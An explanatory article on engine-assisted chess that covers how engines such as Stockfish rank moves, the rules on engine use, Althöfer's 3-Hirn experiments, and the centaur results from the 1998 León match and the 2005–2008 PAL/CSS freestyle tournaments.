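# Engine-assisted chess and who chooses the moves

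## What is engine-assisted chess, and what does it mean to choose a move?

Engine-assisted chess is chess that a person plays with the help of an engine, a program that searches positions and returns moves with a numerical evaluation of each. The player may use the engine during the game, or prepare with it beforehand and then play from memory. Engines overtook the best human players in the mid-2000s and are now much stronger than the people they assist, which raises the question of who chooses the moves. The record of a game shows that White castled on move four, but not whether White weighed the move and wanted it or copied it from a screen.

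### How an engine arrives at a move

In the Berlin Defence, a common opening among grandmasters, each side advances the king's pawn two squares and brings out a knight, White's bishop attacks Black's knight, and Black brings out the other knight. In chess notation this is 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 Nf6. White then has 32 legal moves.

An engine searches through those moves, Black's replies to each, White's answers to the replies, and so on. This tree of moves grows roughly thirtyfold with every half-move (one turn by one side). At each position where the search stops, the engine calculates an evaluation, a number for who stands better. Older engines used hand-written rules that, for example, added points for a knight and subtracted them for an exposed king. Stockfish, a free engine and one of the strongest, now uses a neural network. The engine then passes the numbers back up the tree, keeping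 the branch that is best for whichever side is to move at each turn. A move's evaluation is therefore the number at the end of the line in which both sides play the best moves the search found.

No computer can search the whole tree. The engine saves work by dropping a branch as soon as it finds a reply that makes the branch worse than an option it has already found. It also searches in rounds, each a half-move deeper than the last, so a user can stop it at any moment and take the best move so far.

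In Hintze's TalkChess forum thread *Interpeting Chess Engine Analysis*, a newcomer could not make sense of the numbers. Erhard Henkes, another forum member, replied with Stockfish's output for the Berlin position, showing its best three moves. The last column below is the wins plus half the draws, which is White's expected score per game.

| White's move | Evaluation (pawns) | Wins per 1,000 | Draws | Losses | Expected score |
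| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.O-O (castling) | +0.23 | 19 | 980 | 1 | 0.509 |
| 4.d3 (a quiet pawn move) | at least +0.14 | 12 | 986 | 2 | 0.505 |
| 4.Nc3 (the other knight) | +0.09 | 9 | 988 | 3 | 0.503 |

This is a candidate list, which gives the engine's best few moves in order, each with its evaluation and the continuation the engine predicts. Engines measure evaluations in centipawns, which Plychess' *Stockfish Output Explainer* defines as hundredths of a pawn, so castling leaves White about a quarter of a pawn ahead. To produce the list, Stockfish searched about 696 million positions in seven and a half minutes, reaching a depth of 39 half-moves, and 53 in the longest line.

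The differences are tiny. Castling instead of 4.Nc3 gains 0.006 points a game, or one extra point in about 170 games, and only at the engine's level of play. Club players starting from the same position would lose far more than one or two games in a thousand.

A player at home usually sees the engine's analysis as a number beside the board and a few lines of moves underneath. Many websites and programs also add verdicts such as "blunder". According to the Stockfish FAQ, they derive these labels from the engine's output, and the engine itself does not produce them.

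The engine's list of moves also depends on how deep it has searched and how many moves the player asks for. Lichess, a free chess site, publishes a database of about 395 million positions that Stockfish evaluated in users' browsers. The database's page shows three searches of one sample position. A search for the best three moves, 31 half-moves deep, ranks a pawn advance first at +1.90, just ahead of the bishop move Be4 at +1.86. A search for two moves at depth 34 leaves the pawn advance off the list, and a search for a single move at depth 36 gives Be4 at +3.11. Different users run different versions of Stockfish, so depth may not fully explain these differences. Stockfish's developers advise users to ask for only one move, because searching for alternatives weakens the best move the engine finds.

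When no more than seven pieces remain, including the kings, a player can look up the position in a tablebase, a database that records whether each position is a win, draw or loss with best play on both sides. This result is better than an evaluation because it is exact rather than estimated.

### Ratings and expected scores

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts the score between them. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

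expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

with a win counting 1 and a draw ½. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, 10^(−200/400) is 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76. That player should take about 76 points from 100 games. The formula does not tell how the points come about: 76 wins and 24 losses make 76 points, and so do 52 wins and 48 draws.

The conversion also works in reverse, from expected score to rating difference. Castling's expected score of 0.509 in the Berlin position corresponds to a rating advantage of about 6 points, and the 0.503 of 4.Nc3 to about 2. A player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score one point in a hundred games, so a gap that large is hard to measure. Rating an engine on the human scale runs into this problem. Stockfish's developers now call it almost impossible, since someone would first have to score at least a handful of draws and wins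 against the engine.

### Where a player may use an engine

In advanced chess, each player may consult an engine during the game, under ordinary time limits. Two grandmasters played the first such match in León, Spain, in 1998. Computer-assisted freestyle chess allows any help, including several engines and other people, and players usually compete from home over the internet. In both forms, a centaur is a human and one or more engines playing as one side.

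Correspondence chess gives players days for each move. Its international federation, ICCF (2026), allows 50 days for every ten moves under its standard online time control. Players may consult any publicly available source before they move, including engines and tablebases, and the 2026 rules require every event the federation rates to allow computers. Teammates may discuss their games in a team event, but players in individual events may not ask other people for advice on a position.

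Correspondence chess organisations differ on whether players may use engines. The Correspondence Chess League of America runs "Advanced" games with engines and "Traditional" games without them. Lichess forbids engines in its correspondence games, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* points out the contrast with ICCF, which allows them. Readers therefore need to know which organisation ran an event to interpret a result in "correspondence chess".

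Players may not use engines in over-the-board chess, where both players sit in the same room. *Article 11* of the Laws of Chess, which the international chess federation FIDE (2023) brought into force on 1 January 2023, forbids players to use notes, sources of information or advice during play. It treats advice from an engine the same as advice from a friend. Players may not have an unapproved electronic device in the venue, and a player found carrying one normally loses the game. FIDE aims to apply the same rules to official online events wherever possible.

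The large playing sites have similar bans. Chess.com's *Fair Play Policy* bans engines and tablebases, and Lichess' *Fair Play* page also bans tips from people commenting on a player's live stream. Both sites let players look up opening books in games that allow a day or more per move. Chess.com's help page *What are the sites policies* makes an exception for events that specifically permit engines, such as a computer tournament.

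FIDE's ban on advice applies only during the game. Beforehand, a professional can study the Berlin Defence with an engine, memorise the moves it suggests, and then play them in the game. This is called preparation, and it brings engine moves into tournaments where nobody may use an engine.

"Freestyle Chess" can mean computer-assisted chess, but since 2024 promoters have also used the name for Chess960, a form of chess with a shuffled starting position, in which the players normally sit at a board without help. Readers of chess news will usually meet the newer sense. ChessBase's *The Chess World in 2026* (2026), for example, uses "Freestyle" as the name of a private partner of FIDE in a world championship title. Some Chess960 is also computer-assisted, as ICCF has just created a correspondence world title in Chess960 and allows its players to use engines.

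### Four acts in one choice

Choosing a move involves at least four tasks. The first is setting an aim, such as playing for a win at some risk or steering for a safe draw. The second is proposing candidates, which might mean cutting 32 legal moves down to a few. The third is evaluating those candidates, and the fourth is having the final say on whether to accept a proposed move. A player without help does all four, often too fast to tell them apart. When a player uses an engine, the tasks can be split between them.

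In the Berlin position, for example, Stockfish's numbers favour castling over 4.d3 because castling wins more often and loses less often. But castling lets Black capture a pawn in the centre and head for an early exchange of queens, and some opponents know the resulting endgame by heart. A player who needs a win in the last round might well choose 4.d3 to keep the queens on, even though Stockfish rates it as worse by at most nine hundredths of a pawn. The player sets the aim and makes the final choice, while the engine proposes and evaluates moves. Its programmers designed it to seek the best result against best play, and its output takes no account of the particular opponent.

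Other divisions of the work are just as possible from the same position.

| What happens | Aim | Candidates | Evaluation | Final say |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A club player thinks alone and castles | Player | Player | Player | Player |
| A player who must win takes 4.d3 from the engine's list | Player | Engine | Engine | Player |
| A player thinks of 4.Qe2, which is not on the list, and has the engine check it | Player | Player | Engine | Player |
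| A player always plays the top line, and so castles | Engine's default | Engine | Engine | Player |
| A grandmaster castles from memory, after helpers worked the line out with an engine | Grandmaster and helpers | Engine and helpers | Engine and helpers | Grandmaster |

The last column hardly changes because a person has the final say in every row, including the one where the person contributes nothing else. The final say alone is therefore weak evidence that someone chose the move in any fuller sense. ICCF requires that players "decide their own moves", which, read plainly, reserves the final say for the person and leaves the rest open. A tournament director probably couldn't tell a player who weighed the engine's top line and agreed with it from one who just clicked on it.

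Independent evaluation separates those two players. It is a judgement of the move that the player could reach, or correct, without relying on the engine's number. A player who plays the engine's preferred move without such a judgement is ratifying it. With a strong engine, a ratified move will usually be excellent, so good results cannot show that the person was judging anything.

### Three tests

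One way to find out what the person contributes is to have other people choose, with the same engine, position and thinking time, and see whether the moves change. If five people look at Henkes's list and all five castle, it made no difference who chose. If two of them play 4.d3, the person matters, though perhaps only as a source of variety, since a coin toss would change the moves as well. Finding out whether the change is any good requires comparing results. On Stockfish's own odds, it would take roughly two thousand games with each move to distinguish the gap between castling and 4.d3 from chance.

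The reverse experiment is to replace the engine and keep the person. In the Lichess sample position, a player who follows the top line advances the pawn after one search and plays Be4 after another. A player who relies on an independent evaluation should play the same move both times. The experiment works only where the engines disagree. If both engines rank castling first and the player castles both times, we can't tell from the moves whether the player followed the engine or independently agreed with it.

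Offering a bad move and seeing whether the player refuses it tests the player's judgment more directly than either swap does. Suppose the screen showed 4.Nxe5 at the top of the list with a favorable +0.30. The move loses a knight for a pawn, since Black can recapture. A beginner might play it anyway, but an experienced player would refuse it and suspect the software. If the screen instead listed 4.d3 and 4.Nc3 in the wrong order, probably nobody would object, because hardly anyone could defend a ranking based on a difference of five hundredths of a pawn. A refusal therefore shows independent evaluation only for errors about as large as the one refused, or larger, and the result depends heavily on which bad moves the tester picks. The tester also has to count the good moves that the player turns down, since someone who distrusts every surprising suggestion will refuse the bad ones too.

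## How much can a person add by choosing between two computer moves?

In 1985 the German mathematician Ingo Althöfer tested how much a person can add with the final say and little else. In his arrangement, which he called 3-Hirn ("triple brain"), two chess programs each propose a move, and a person, the coordinator, picks one of the two. The coordinator can never play a third move, so if the programs propose the same move, the coordinator must play it.

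*The "Dreihirn"* (Althöfer, 1985) addressed a weakness in the chess programs of the time, which calculated captures and threats a few moves ahead but played without a plan when the opponent gave them nothing to react to. In 1984 the Scottish international master David Levy had played four games against Cray Blitz, the computer world champion. He kept the positions closed, waited until the program had weakened itself with aimless moves, and then won easily. Althöfer thought that somebody should supply the missing plan. He took the method from architecture, where the builder of a stadium invites several designs and a jury picks one. The programs would propose moves free of gross tactical errors, and a human coordinator would choose between them on longer-term grounds.

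He had wanted to write a program for the coordinator's job. He put a human there as a stopgap because he could not yet say which criteria the program should use.

In the first trial, the coordinator used Mephisto II and Mephisto III, two mid-range chess computers that often proposed different moves. He entered the position in both, let them think, then stopped them, compared their answers and chose one. He gave them longer in tactically difficult positions, but he decided when to stop them without looking at their current candidate moves.

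### The results up to 1996

The chess programmer Chris Whittington listed the results up to then in *AEGON news 2* (1996). Althöfer was the coordinator throughout, and his own rating stayed around 1900 to 1950. The last column below is the team's rating minus the average rating of its two programs.

| Year | Programs' ratings | Opponents | Games | Team's rating | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
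| 1985 | 1500 and 1500 | Club players | 20 | 1720 | 220 |
| 1987 | 1800 and 1800 | Strong club players | 20 | 2100 | 300 |
| 1989 | 1960 and 2090 | An international master rated 2400 | 8 | 2250 | 225 |
| 1992 | 2230 and 2260 | Masters and computers | 25 | 2500 | 255 |
| 1993 | 2250 and 2260 | Humans at the AEGON tournament | 6 | 2400 | 145 |
| 1994 | 2230 and 2260 | "Humans" at the Clodra tournament | 6 | 2550 | 305 |
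| 1995 | 2450 and 2390 | Grandmaster Lutz, rated 2575 | 8 | 2525 | 105 |
| 1996 | 2370 and 2370 | Humans at the AEGON tournament | 6 | Not given | – |

The 1985 team won 7 of its 20 games and lost the other 13, yet its rating was 220 points higher than its programs' ratings. A rating also depends on the strength of the opponents. Under the Elo formula, a score of 7 out of 20 is expected of a player about 108 points weaker than the opposition, so the team's rating of 1720 implies that its opponents averaged about 1830. A program rated 1500 would be expected to score 0.13 points a game against them, or two to three points in 20 games, compared with the team's seven.

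Althöfer playing alone would have expected twelve or thirteen. The 1985 team was stronger than its programs but about 200 rating points weaker than Althöfer, probably because the programs were so weak that they still made the tactical errors he was relying on them to avoid. A team shows augmentation if it does better than the human alone, and synergy if it also does better than the engine alone. By Whittington's figures, the 1985 team did not show augmentation or synergy, but every team from 1987 to 1995 showed both.

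The 1992 result is the best supported of the later ones. The programs' ratings averaged 2245 and the team's reached 2500, a gain of 255 rating points. The Elo formula gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−255/400)), or about 0.81. Against an opponent at the programs' own level, the team should score about 81 points in 100 games, while either program alone would score about 50.

All of these ratings are based on few games, as Whittington warned. If a team scores 3 out of 6, changing one loss to a win raises its rating by 120 points, about half the gain in question. In a 25-game series, the same change adds 28 points. For the 1985 team, chance alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1530 to 1890. The opponents also changed from year to year, and a fairer comparison would have had the programs play the same people without human help.

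The six games against humans in the 1994 row also don't fit the tournament. Clodra had seven rounds, and Althöfer described the field as three humans rated between 1800 and 2200, eight programs and his own team. He played a program in round three.

Althöfer (2015), in *Intelligent Game Play by Robots*, summed up the experiments of 1985 to 1997 as a gain of 200 points across a wide range of programs and opponents. The gain looks steadier in his later table than in Whittington's. The later table, which the forum member mwyoung copied from Althöfer's website in *3-Hirn?*, lists the 1995 programs at 2350 and the team at 2540, a gain of 190 points rather than Whittington's 105. It also merges 1992 and 1993 into one row at 2500, though Whittington had the 1993 team at 2400. It is unclear which figures are right, so I'd trust a range of 100 to 300 points more than a constant 200.

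### Was it the person or the mixture?

In 1988, Althöfer tested whether two programs play better together than alone even when no person chooses between their moves. He let a coin choose between the proposals of Rebel 5 and Forte A. The coin-tossing team drew 8–8 with Rebel 5 and beat Forte A 8½–7½, scoring 16½ points in 32 games. A 200-point rating gain would have meant about 24. The result suggests that mixing the moves added little and that the gain came from how Althöfer chose, although the test was small and the opponents were programs rather than people.

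In a game at the 1994 Clodra tournament, for example, Althöfer's team, playing White, had a very bad position against a program called Schach 3.0. He thought that most ordinary chess computers would have lost it. He believed he had found a "secret" path to counterplay by choosing 30.h3 and 35.h4, between which White moved a bishop back and forth. White's g- and h-pawns then advanced towards Black's king with 40.g4, 42.g5, 43.h5 and 44.h6+, and White won. However, Black had made a bad knight retreat on move 42, and Althöfer himself said that any average program would have won after that.

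He could play h4 only when one of the programs' searches produced it, for whatever reason, and he then had to recognise that it fitted.

The coordinator also had to know how far to trust each program, which is a different skill from judging the position. By the 1990s Althöfer was looking at the programs' evaluations and expected continuations as well as their moves. He called the 1996 AEGON tournament terrible because he couldn't interpret the numbers from M-Chess, one of his two programs.

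### Longer menus

Althöfer estimated that two programs of similar strength disagree in about 40% of positions in a typical game, so the coordinator has nothing to decide on most moves. In 1996 he tried a version called Double-Fritz with Boss, in which a single program, Fritz 4, displayed its two best moves and Althöfer, the "Boss", picked one. In a later table, he put Fritz at 2350 and the team at 2550. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Ingo Althöfer* page also lists his 1997 article about a human-machine team that beat grandmaster Timoshchenko.

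A coordinator who gets two moves from one program has a choice on almost every turn, but often only one of the moves is playable. For example, if the opponent has just captured a queen and only one move recaptures it, the second-best move loses. Asking for two moves also slows the search, which is why Stockfish's developers advise users to ask for only one. In 1999, Althöfer and Fritz 5 played a four-game match in Santiago against Rodrigo Vasquez, an international master rated 2433, with Fritz showing two or three moves at a time. Uri Blass, a regular in computer chess forums, objected that the slower search might make Fritz miss a better third move. Althöfer replied in *Multi-Fritz with Boss versus IM R. Vasquez* (1999) that most of Blass's comments were right.

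List-3-Hirn combined the two designs. Two programs each listed several of their best moves, and the human chose from both lists. With three moves per list, the human had between three and six different moves to choose from. Althöfer (1998) reported that with two commercial programs he beat grandmaster Artur Yusupov 5–3 over eight games of shuffle chess, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares, so memorised openings are useless. A 5–3 score corresponds to a rating about 90 points above the opponent's. That is a remarkable result for a club player, though the score would have been 4–4 if one of his wins had been a loss.

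*Multiple Choice Systems for Decision Support* extends the method to any problem in which computers produce a few solutions and a person picks one. In chess, Althöfer (2000) claimed that an amateur could improve much stronger programs by more than 200 rating points. He later paired a grandmaster with a slow computer against a program on a fast computer.

### Attempts with stronger engines

Althöfer's programs were rated at most around 2550, by his own figures. Attempts to test whether the gain holds with much stronger engines were informal.

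In the forum thread *Double Stockfish with CCC as Boss vs. Houdini 3 Match*, mwyoung wanted to test the claim that a person choosing between its moves adds 200 rating points, give or take 50, to a program of any strength. Stockfish 2.3.1 would show its two best moves, and forum members would have 24 hours to vote for one. Their opponent would be Houdini 3, another leading engine. He estimated the Stockfish team's rating at 3381, including the 200 points, and Houdini's at 3286.

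The match could not have settled much. Even if the rating estimates were right, a 95-point lead predicts an average score of only 0.63 per game, so Houdini could easily win a single game. Stockfish also got ten minutes a move, while Houdini got five. The voters could consult any device, including other engines, so a win would not have shown that human judgment was responsible. A forum moderator predicted that the match would "prove nothing" but be fun.

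On the first move, Stockfish's two options were a quiet king move, evaluated at +0.08, and a small pawn move, at 0.00. Andrew Case, another member, would have liked to push the g-pawn two squares, a sharper try against a computer, but that wasn't one of them. He objected that in a real partnership the human could add candidate moves.

Others replaced the human chooser with a program, as Althöfer had first intended. Mathias Feist wrote an automatic coordinator for Fritz and other programs, and Althöfer's doctoral student Stefan Meyer-Kahlen wrote one based on his own program, Shredder. In *Triple Brain*, Jaimes Conda described the Shredder version, in which a third engine decides between two others, and asked whether anyone had shown it to be an advantage. In the thread *Would the Triple-Brain Concept be a match for the new Rybka?*, Blass called the triple brain a failure unless someone wrote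 a smart program to choose the move. As another participant pointed out, two engines sharing a computer each get only half the search time, so the chooser must make up for that loss before the team gains anything.

These are opinions and test plans, not measurements, so Althöfer's 200 points rem ​ains a finding about the programs of the 1980s and 1990s, which had weaknesses that a good club player could see.

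### Twenty-one choices against Axel Boldt

For one of the 1985 games, Althöfer published both programs' proposals on every move. The team had White against Axel Boldt, a club player, in the last game of the tournament. These are some of the moves:

| Move | Mephisto II | Mephisto III | Played |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | e4 | e4 | e4 |
| 2 | Nc3 | d4 | Nc3 |
| 25 | Qxh6 | Nf6+ | Qxh6 |
| 27 | b4 | h3 | b4 |
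| 28 | Nac4 | Qh4 | Nac4 |
| 33 | Kh1 | Kh1 | Kh1 |

The programs agreed on 12 of White's 33 moves. For the other 21, Althöfer chose Mephisto II's proposal 13 times and Mephisto III's 8 times.

We can measure Althöfer's share of the decisions in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so his 21 choices between two moves contain at most 21 bits. A player without help picks from about 30 legal moves each time, which is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, per move and roughly 160 bits over 33 moves. On this count, Althöfer supplied at most 13% of the information in White's moves. The programs supplied the rest by narrowing about 30 legal moves to one or two.

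Both numbers are rough. Some positions offered far fewer than 30 moves, and 33.Kh1 was the only legal move in its position. Althöfer's 21 bits are also an upper limit. He wrote that he always took the sharper alternative, so his choices carried less information for anyone who knew this and could tell which move was sharper.

The larger problem is that the number of bits doesn't measure how much each choice matters. On move 2, Althöfer chose Nc3 over d4, which counts as one bit. White then played d4 on move 3 and reached the same position as if d4 had come first.

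By move 25 White was winning, with two extra pawns. A black pawn on e6 was attacking White's knight on d5. According to Althöfer's notes, the rook move 25.Rae1 would have won directly. It pins the pawn to the black king, so the pawn can't take the knight. But Mephisto II proposed taking another pawn with the queen, and Mephisto III proposed a knight check. Even if Althöfer had seen the rook move during the game, he couldn't have played it, because the rules only let him choose between the two proposals.

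Three moves later, Mephisto III proposed 28.Qh4, a playable move that Althöfer later judged unclear, but he chose Mephisto II's 28.Nac4 instead. Boldt replied 28...Qxc4, giving up his queen for the knight. White's other knight could take the queen, but it was guarding g2, and once it left, Black's rook and bishop would force mate there. (The published score puts that knight on c3, where White already had a pawn. It must have been on e3.) Althöfer had made this possible a move earlier by choosing 27.b4 over h3, because the pawn on b3 had protected c4. White resigned five moves later.

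Althöfer admitted that he had completely missed the queen sacrifice, which also lay deeper than the programs had searched. He had left the tactics to the programs, so when Mephisto II proposed a tactical blunder, he had no independent evaluation to check it against. List-3-Hirn's larger choice of moves might have included 25.Rae1, but it would also have included more moves like 28.Nac4.

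## Why did human and computer teams win the early tournaments?

Unlike Althöfer, who could only play moves that his programs had proposed, the grandmasters who met in León in June 1998 could play any move they chose. Garry Kasparov, the leading player of the time, had thought up the match and called the format advanced chess. He and Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria each had a PC with an engine at the board and 60 minutes per game. According to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*, they agreed to use databases of past games only in games three and four.

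The match ended 3–3, with two wins each and two draws. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) attributed the difference to the machine, which had "nullified" his advantage in calculating tactics, the short forcing sequences of captures and threats. On this account, tactics were where Kasparov was furthest ahead. With an engine both players had near-perfect tactics, so Topalov gained more and the two were left to compete on planning.

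Ten games are weak evidence for that. If Kasparov had won one of the games he lost, the León score would have been 4–2, which would have surprised nobody. He also described the experience as disturbing and said the clock left little time to consult the engine.

Some journalists thought the exercise was a waste of time. Hartston (1998), in *Chess*, his newspaper column, called it "rather pointless". In a mocking column, "Colonel" Walter Polhill (1998, in *Chess*) suggested that a world champion who needs a computer to help him think should consider giving up. Polhill found decent chess only in the five-minute play-off, which Kasparov won without a computer. But according to Polhill's own notes, the first 21 moves of that game repeated the first game of the match, which was computer-assisted.

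The next year, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 on identical hardware, with each player free to choose among four engines. Speelman (1999), in *Chess*, attributed the result to the players rather than to Karpov's choice of engine. Anand was by then the stronger player, and he was also far quicker with chess software than anyone Speelman had seen, while Karpov reportedly preferred to study games from printouts. A single match can't show how much each advantage contributed. Testing that would require someone who was good with engines but bad at chess to play grandmasters.

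### Two amateurs and three computers

The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* held eight computer-assisted freestyle chess tournaments, known as the PAL/CSS tournaments, on the Playchess server between 2005 and 2008. Entrants could let an engine play by itself, so teams of humans and computers, called centaurs, competed in the same events as unassisted engines. In most of the tournaments, each player had 60 minutes for the game plus 15 seconds a move.

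Many people expected Hydra, a computer with special chess chips that the PAL Group itself was developing, to win the first tournament easily. Two Hydra machines entered and neither reached the quarter-finals. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) lists the 16-processor machine, which played alone, in 24th place out of 43, and the 32-processor machine, which played with some human intervention, in 16th. The larger machine was running software that its team had installed two days earlier and had not fully tested.

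Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. The only engine playing alone, Dieb Fritz, lost to grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev, who had a weaker machine. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) includes one of their games, in which Dieb Fritz fixed two of its pawns on dark squares, where they blocked its own dark-squared bishop. Kosyrev exchanged pieces until, more than twenty moves later, he had a knight against that bishop, and he won. Engines of the time did not search far enough ahead to detect this problem.

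The last team, ZackS, had won the qualifier with 6 points out of 7 and the main tournament with 6½ out of 8. Spectators suspected that Kasparov was helping. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that he denied any part in it and added that outside help would have been legal anyway, because only the moves played counted. In the final ZackS beat a team led by the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2½–1½. The organisers then identified the winners as Steven Cramton (rated 1685) and Zackary Stephen (rated about 1400), two amateurs from New Hampshire.

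Cramton and Stephen described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three ordinary PCs and mostly used two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. On each move they listed candidate moves, usually three or fewer, based on their experience of similar positions or on what the engines agreed on. They split the analysis of these lines between them. When one of them found something strong, they looked at it together and compared the two engines' evaluations.

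When the engines disagreed, the two men had to judge which to trust in that kind of position. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the Playchess server, so he had seen many of the ways each engine went wrong. For the openings, they relied on their own repertoire and statistics from game databases.

They also claimed to get past the engines' horizon, the depth at which a search stops. A person can do this by playing out a promising line on the screen and restarting the search from its end. If an engine searches 20 half-moves deep and the user first steps six moves by each side down one line, the search reaches 32 half-moves along that line. There isn't time to do this for every line, so somebody has to choose which lines to extend. Unlike Althöfer, a person who works this way also affects what the engines propose.

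The method failed when a position was too complicated to analyse in the time they had. In the quarter-final they played Rentner2, the international master Jörg Blauert with a computer. They could not decide how to evaluate one pawn move and were soon close to losing. In the next game they argued over a promising position, missed the best continuation and lost their advantage, but they still won the match.

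### What the person did, move by move

Stephen annotated the third game of the final, the only decisive one of the four. Dobrov's team had surprised ZackS in the first game with a move order they couldn't answer, so ZackS switched to another line of the Sicilian Defence, which Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games. On move 7 they had two respectable moves and chose 7.Bb3 because they guessed that Dobrov would reply 7...b5 without much thought, the reply Stephen had analysed most. They guessed correctly, and no engine's evaluation could have taken that guess about Dobrov into account.

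On move 15 Black attacked a white bishop, which players had usually retreated. ZackS left it there and played 16.f6, a move Stephen had found in a correspondence game some months before. Each side took a bishop, and Black's king lost its cover. Two moves later ZackS played 18.Qf4 instead of the queen move Stephen had prepared, after finding that it kept Black's rook from its only active square.

The most telling decision came on move 23, when the team, playing White, was a pawn ahead. Nearly every engine they consulted preferred 23.h3, but they played 23.Qe3 because they thought it would make Black misplace his queen before he could advance his centre pawns. Black did move the queen, and White played h3 one move later. The team had its own reason for rejecting the engines' first choice, which is a sign of independent evaluation. It is harder to say whether the reason was good, because Stephen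 does not give the engines' scores and the two moves may have been almost equal.

The team wasn't always so sure of itself. After move 27, Fritz 8 rated Black slightly better, and Stephen admitted that he understood only afterwards why opening the queenside had helped White. By move 34, almost any engine showed a forced win.

Moves that differ from an engine's choice are even harder to interpret from outside. In one quarter-final game, the spectators' engines all predicted 30.Re1, but ZackS played the stronger 30.Rg5. The players may have found the move themselves, or their own engines may have found it with a longer search.

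By contrast, the winner of the fifth tournament, in 2007, was a Danish mathematician rated 2163 who entered alone as Flying Saucers. In the final he used a single engine, Rybka, because he thought that knowing one engine's faults was more useful than consulting a second engine. He ran two copies, one searching only for the best move, as deeply as possible, and the other listing two to four moves so that he could see at once whether he had a real choice.

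In an earlier game of that tournament, against a team called Averell, the position after 23 moves looked like a draw. He knew that Rybka and most other engines misjudged pawn endings from a distance, so he looked for one and found a line starting with 28.Re8+ that exchanges all the queens and rooks and leaves White with a winning pawn ending. None of the engines he tried recognised the move's strength in a reasonable time. Black could still have drawn on move 25, but played another pawn move instead and lost. He had corrected the engines where he knew they were weak, and the result can be checked on the board.

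### Kasparov's claim about process

Kasparov concluded from the 2005 result that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and a worse process. He attributed the amateurs' win to their skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions.

ZackS scored 6½ out of 8 in the main event, which the Elo formula predicts for a player about 255 points above the opposition, so the result was more than one lucky game in the final. But "weak human" is misleading, because Cramton and Stephen were weak at chess only without a computer. They may have been among the most practised people in the world at choosing moves with several engines in an hour, and they had prepared their openings extensively. The claim holds only if "process" includes this practice and preparation.

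Later tournaments support the claim about strong humans. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who reported on the series and played in it under the name Ciron, noted after the third event that few of the highest-rated players had beaten the specialists in computer-assisted play (Nickel). About 20 titled players took part in the sixth event, in June 2007, and no grandmaster reached the final.

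The claim about strong computers held up less well. Nickel reports in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Zor_champ, a Hydra-based team, won in 2006, ahead of Vasik Rajlich, an international master playing with his own engine, Rybka. Another copy of Rybka, playing unassisted, came third. Nickel does not say how much Zor_champ's operators intervened, so this isn't a clear win for a machine alone. The organisers had shortened the games to 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, and they planned to return to the longer limit so that the humans could contribute more. A person who needs several minutes to explore a line can't add much in games that short.

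By the sixth tournament the longer time limit was back, and engines playing alone had nearly caught up. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, estimated that about half of the 112 entrants let an engine play automatically. He counted five engine-only players among the ten finalists, about the share expected if human help made no difference to qualifying. Mission Control, a 32-processor machine running Rybka by itself, came first with 6½ out of 8, and ZackS came 54th.

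In the final, three weeks later, Mission Control scored 4 out of 9 and finished sixth. Rajlich's team won with 6. Only one of the five players Nickel had listed as engine-only finished in the top half. He was Nick Carlin, an English IT expert who played as Flyingfatman, and he had already begun to intervene in his last three games of the main event.

*Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) uses Carlin's first-round win over Mission Control to illustrate the horizon, the limit on how far ahead an engine searches. Carlin chose an opening line with a fairly new move, and Mission Control kept replying quickly when it needed a long search. After a short analysis with his engine, Carlin played 24.Bc7. The move's point became clear only with 30.Qxf5, which lets Black take a rook but leads to a decisive attack. The search by Rybka, Mission Control's engine, had not reached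 that far when it allowed 24.Bc7. Rybka detected the danger two or three moves later, and its operator resigned after move 26.

Human and engine play were hard to separate even in this final. Klosterfrau, the international master Dennis Breder, tied for second place but intervened in only two of his nine games. He also gained about half a point when Rentner2 ran out of time in a drawish position. Nickel still considered the event a victory for centaurs, and the top of the table supports him, but ten players with nine games each are too few to show a small advantage reliably.

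Nickel's rating list from July 2007, based on 2,445 games, put Rajlich at 2740 and ZackS in 33rd place at 2616 after 65 games. A gap of 124 points predicts that Rajlich would score about 67 points out of 100 against ZackS. The process that ZackS used to win in 2005 stayed competitive for two years, but it no longer beat strong players who also knew their engines well. Those players didn't stay on top for long either. According to ChessBase, no previous champion reached the final of the eighth tournament in April 2008.

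### Agreement with a stronger engine

Tournament results depend on the luck of the pairings and the clock as well as the quality of the moves. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess statistics, measured the moves directly. In the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used Stockfish 4, a chess engine released in August 2013, to search each position in the games 19 half-moves deep.

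Regan measured move-matching, which is how often a player's move was Stockfish's first choice. He also measured average error, the average difference between Stockfish's evaluation of its own choice and its evaluation of the move played. In the Berlin position from the opening section, castling is the engine's first choice and has no error, while 4.Nc3 has an error of 0.14 pawns. Regan left out positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead, because accuracy hardly matters there.

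He compared 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 with about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. Each performance contained at least 100 moves. If the two groups had been equally good, freestyle players would have filled about 25 of the top 50 places for move-matching, but they filled 42. On average error, however, they took slightly less than their expected share of the top places, mainly because engines in a series of slower test matches did so well.

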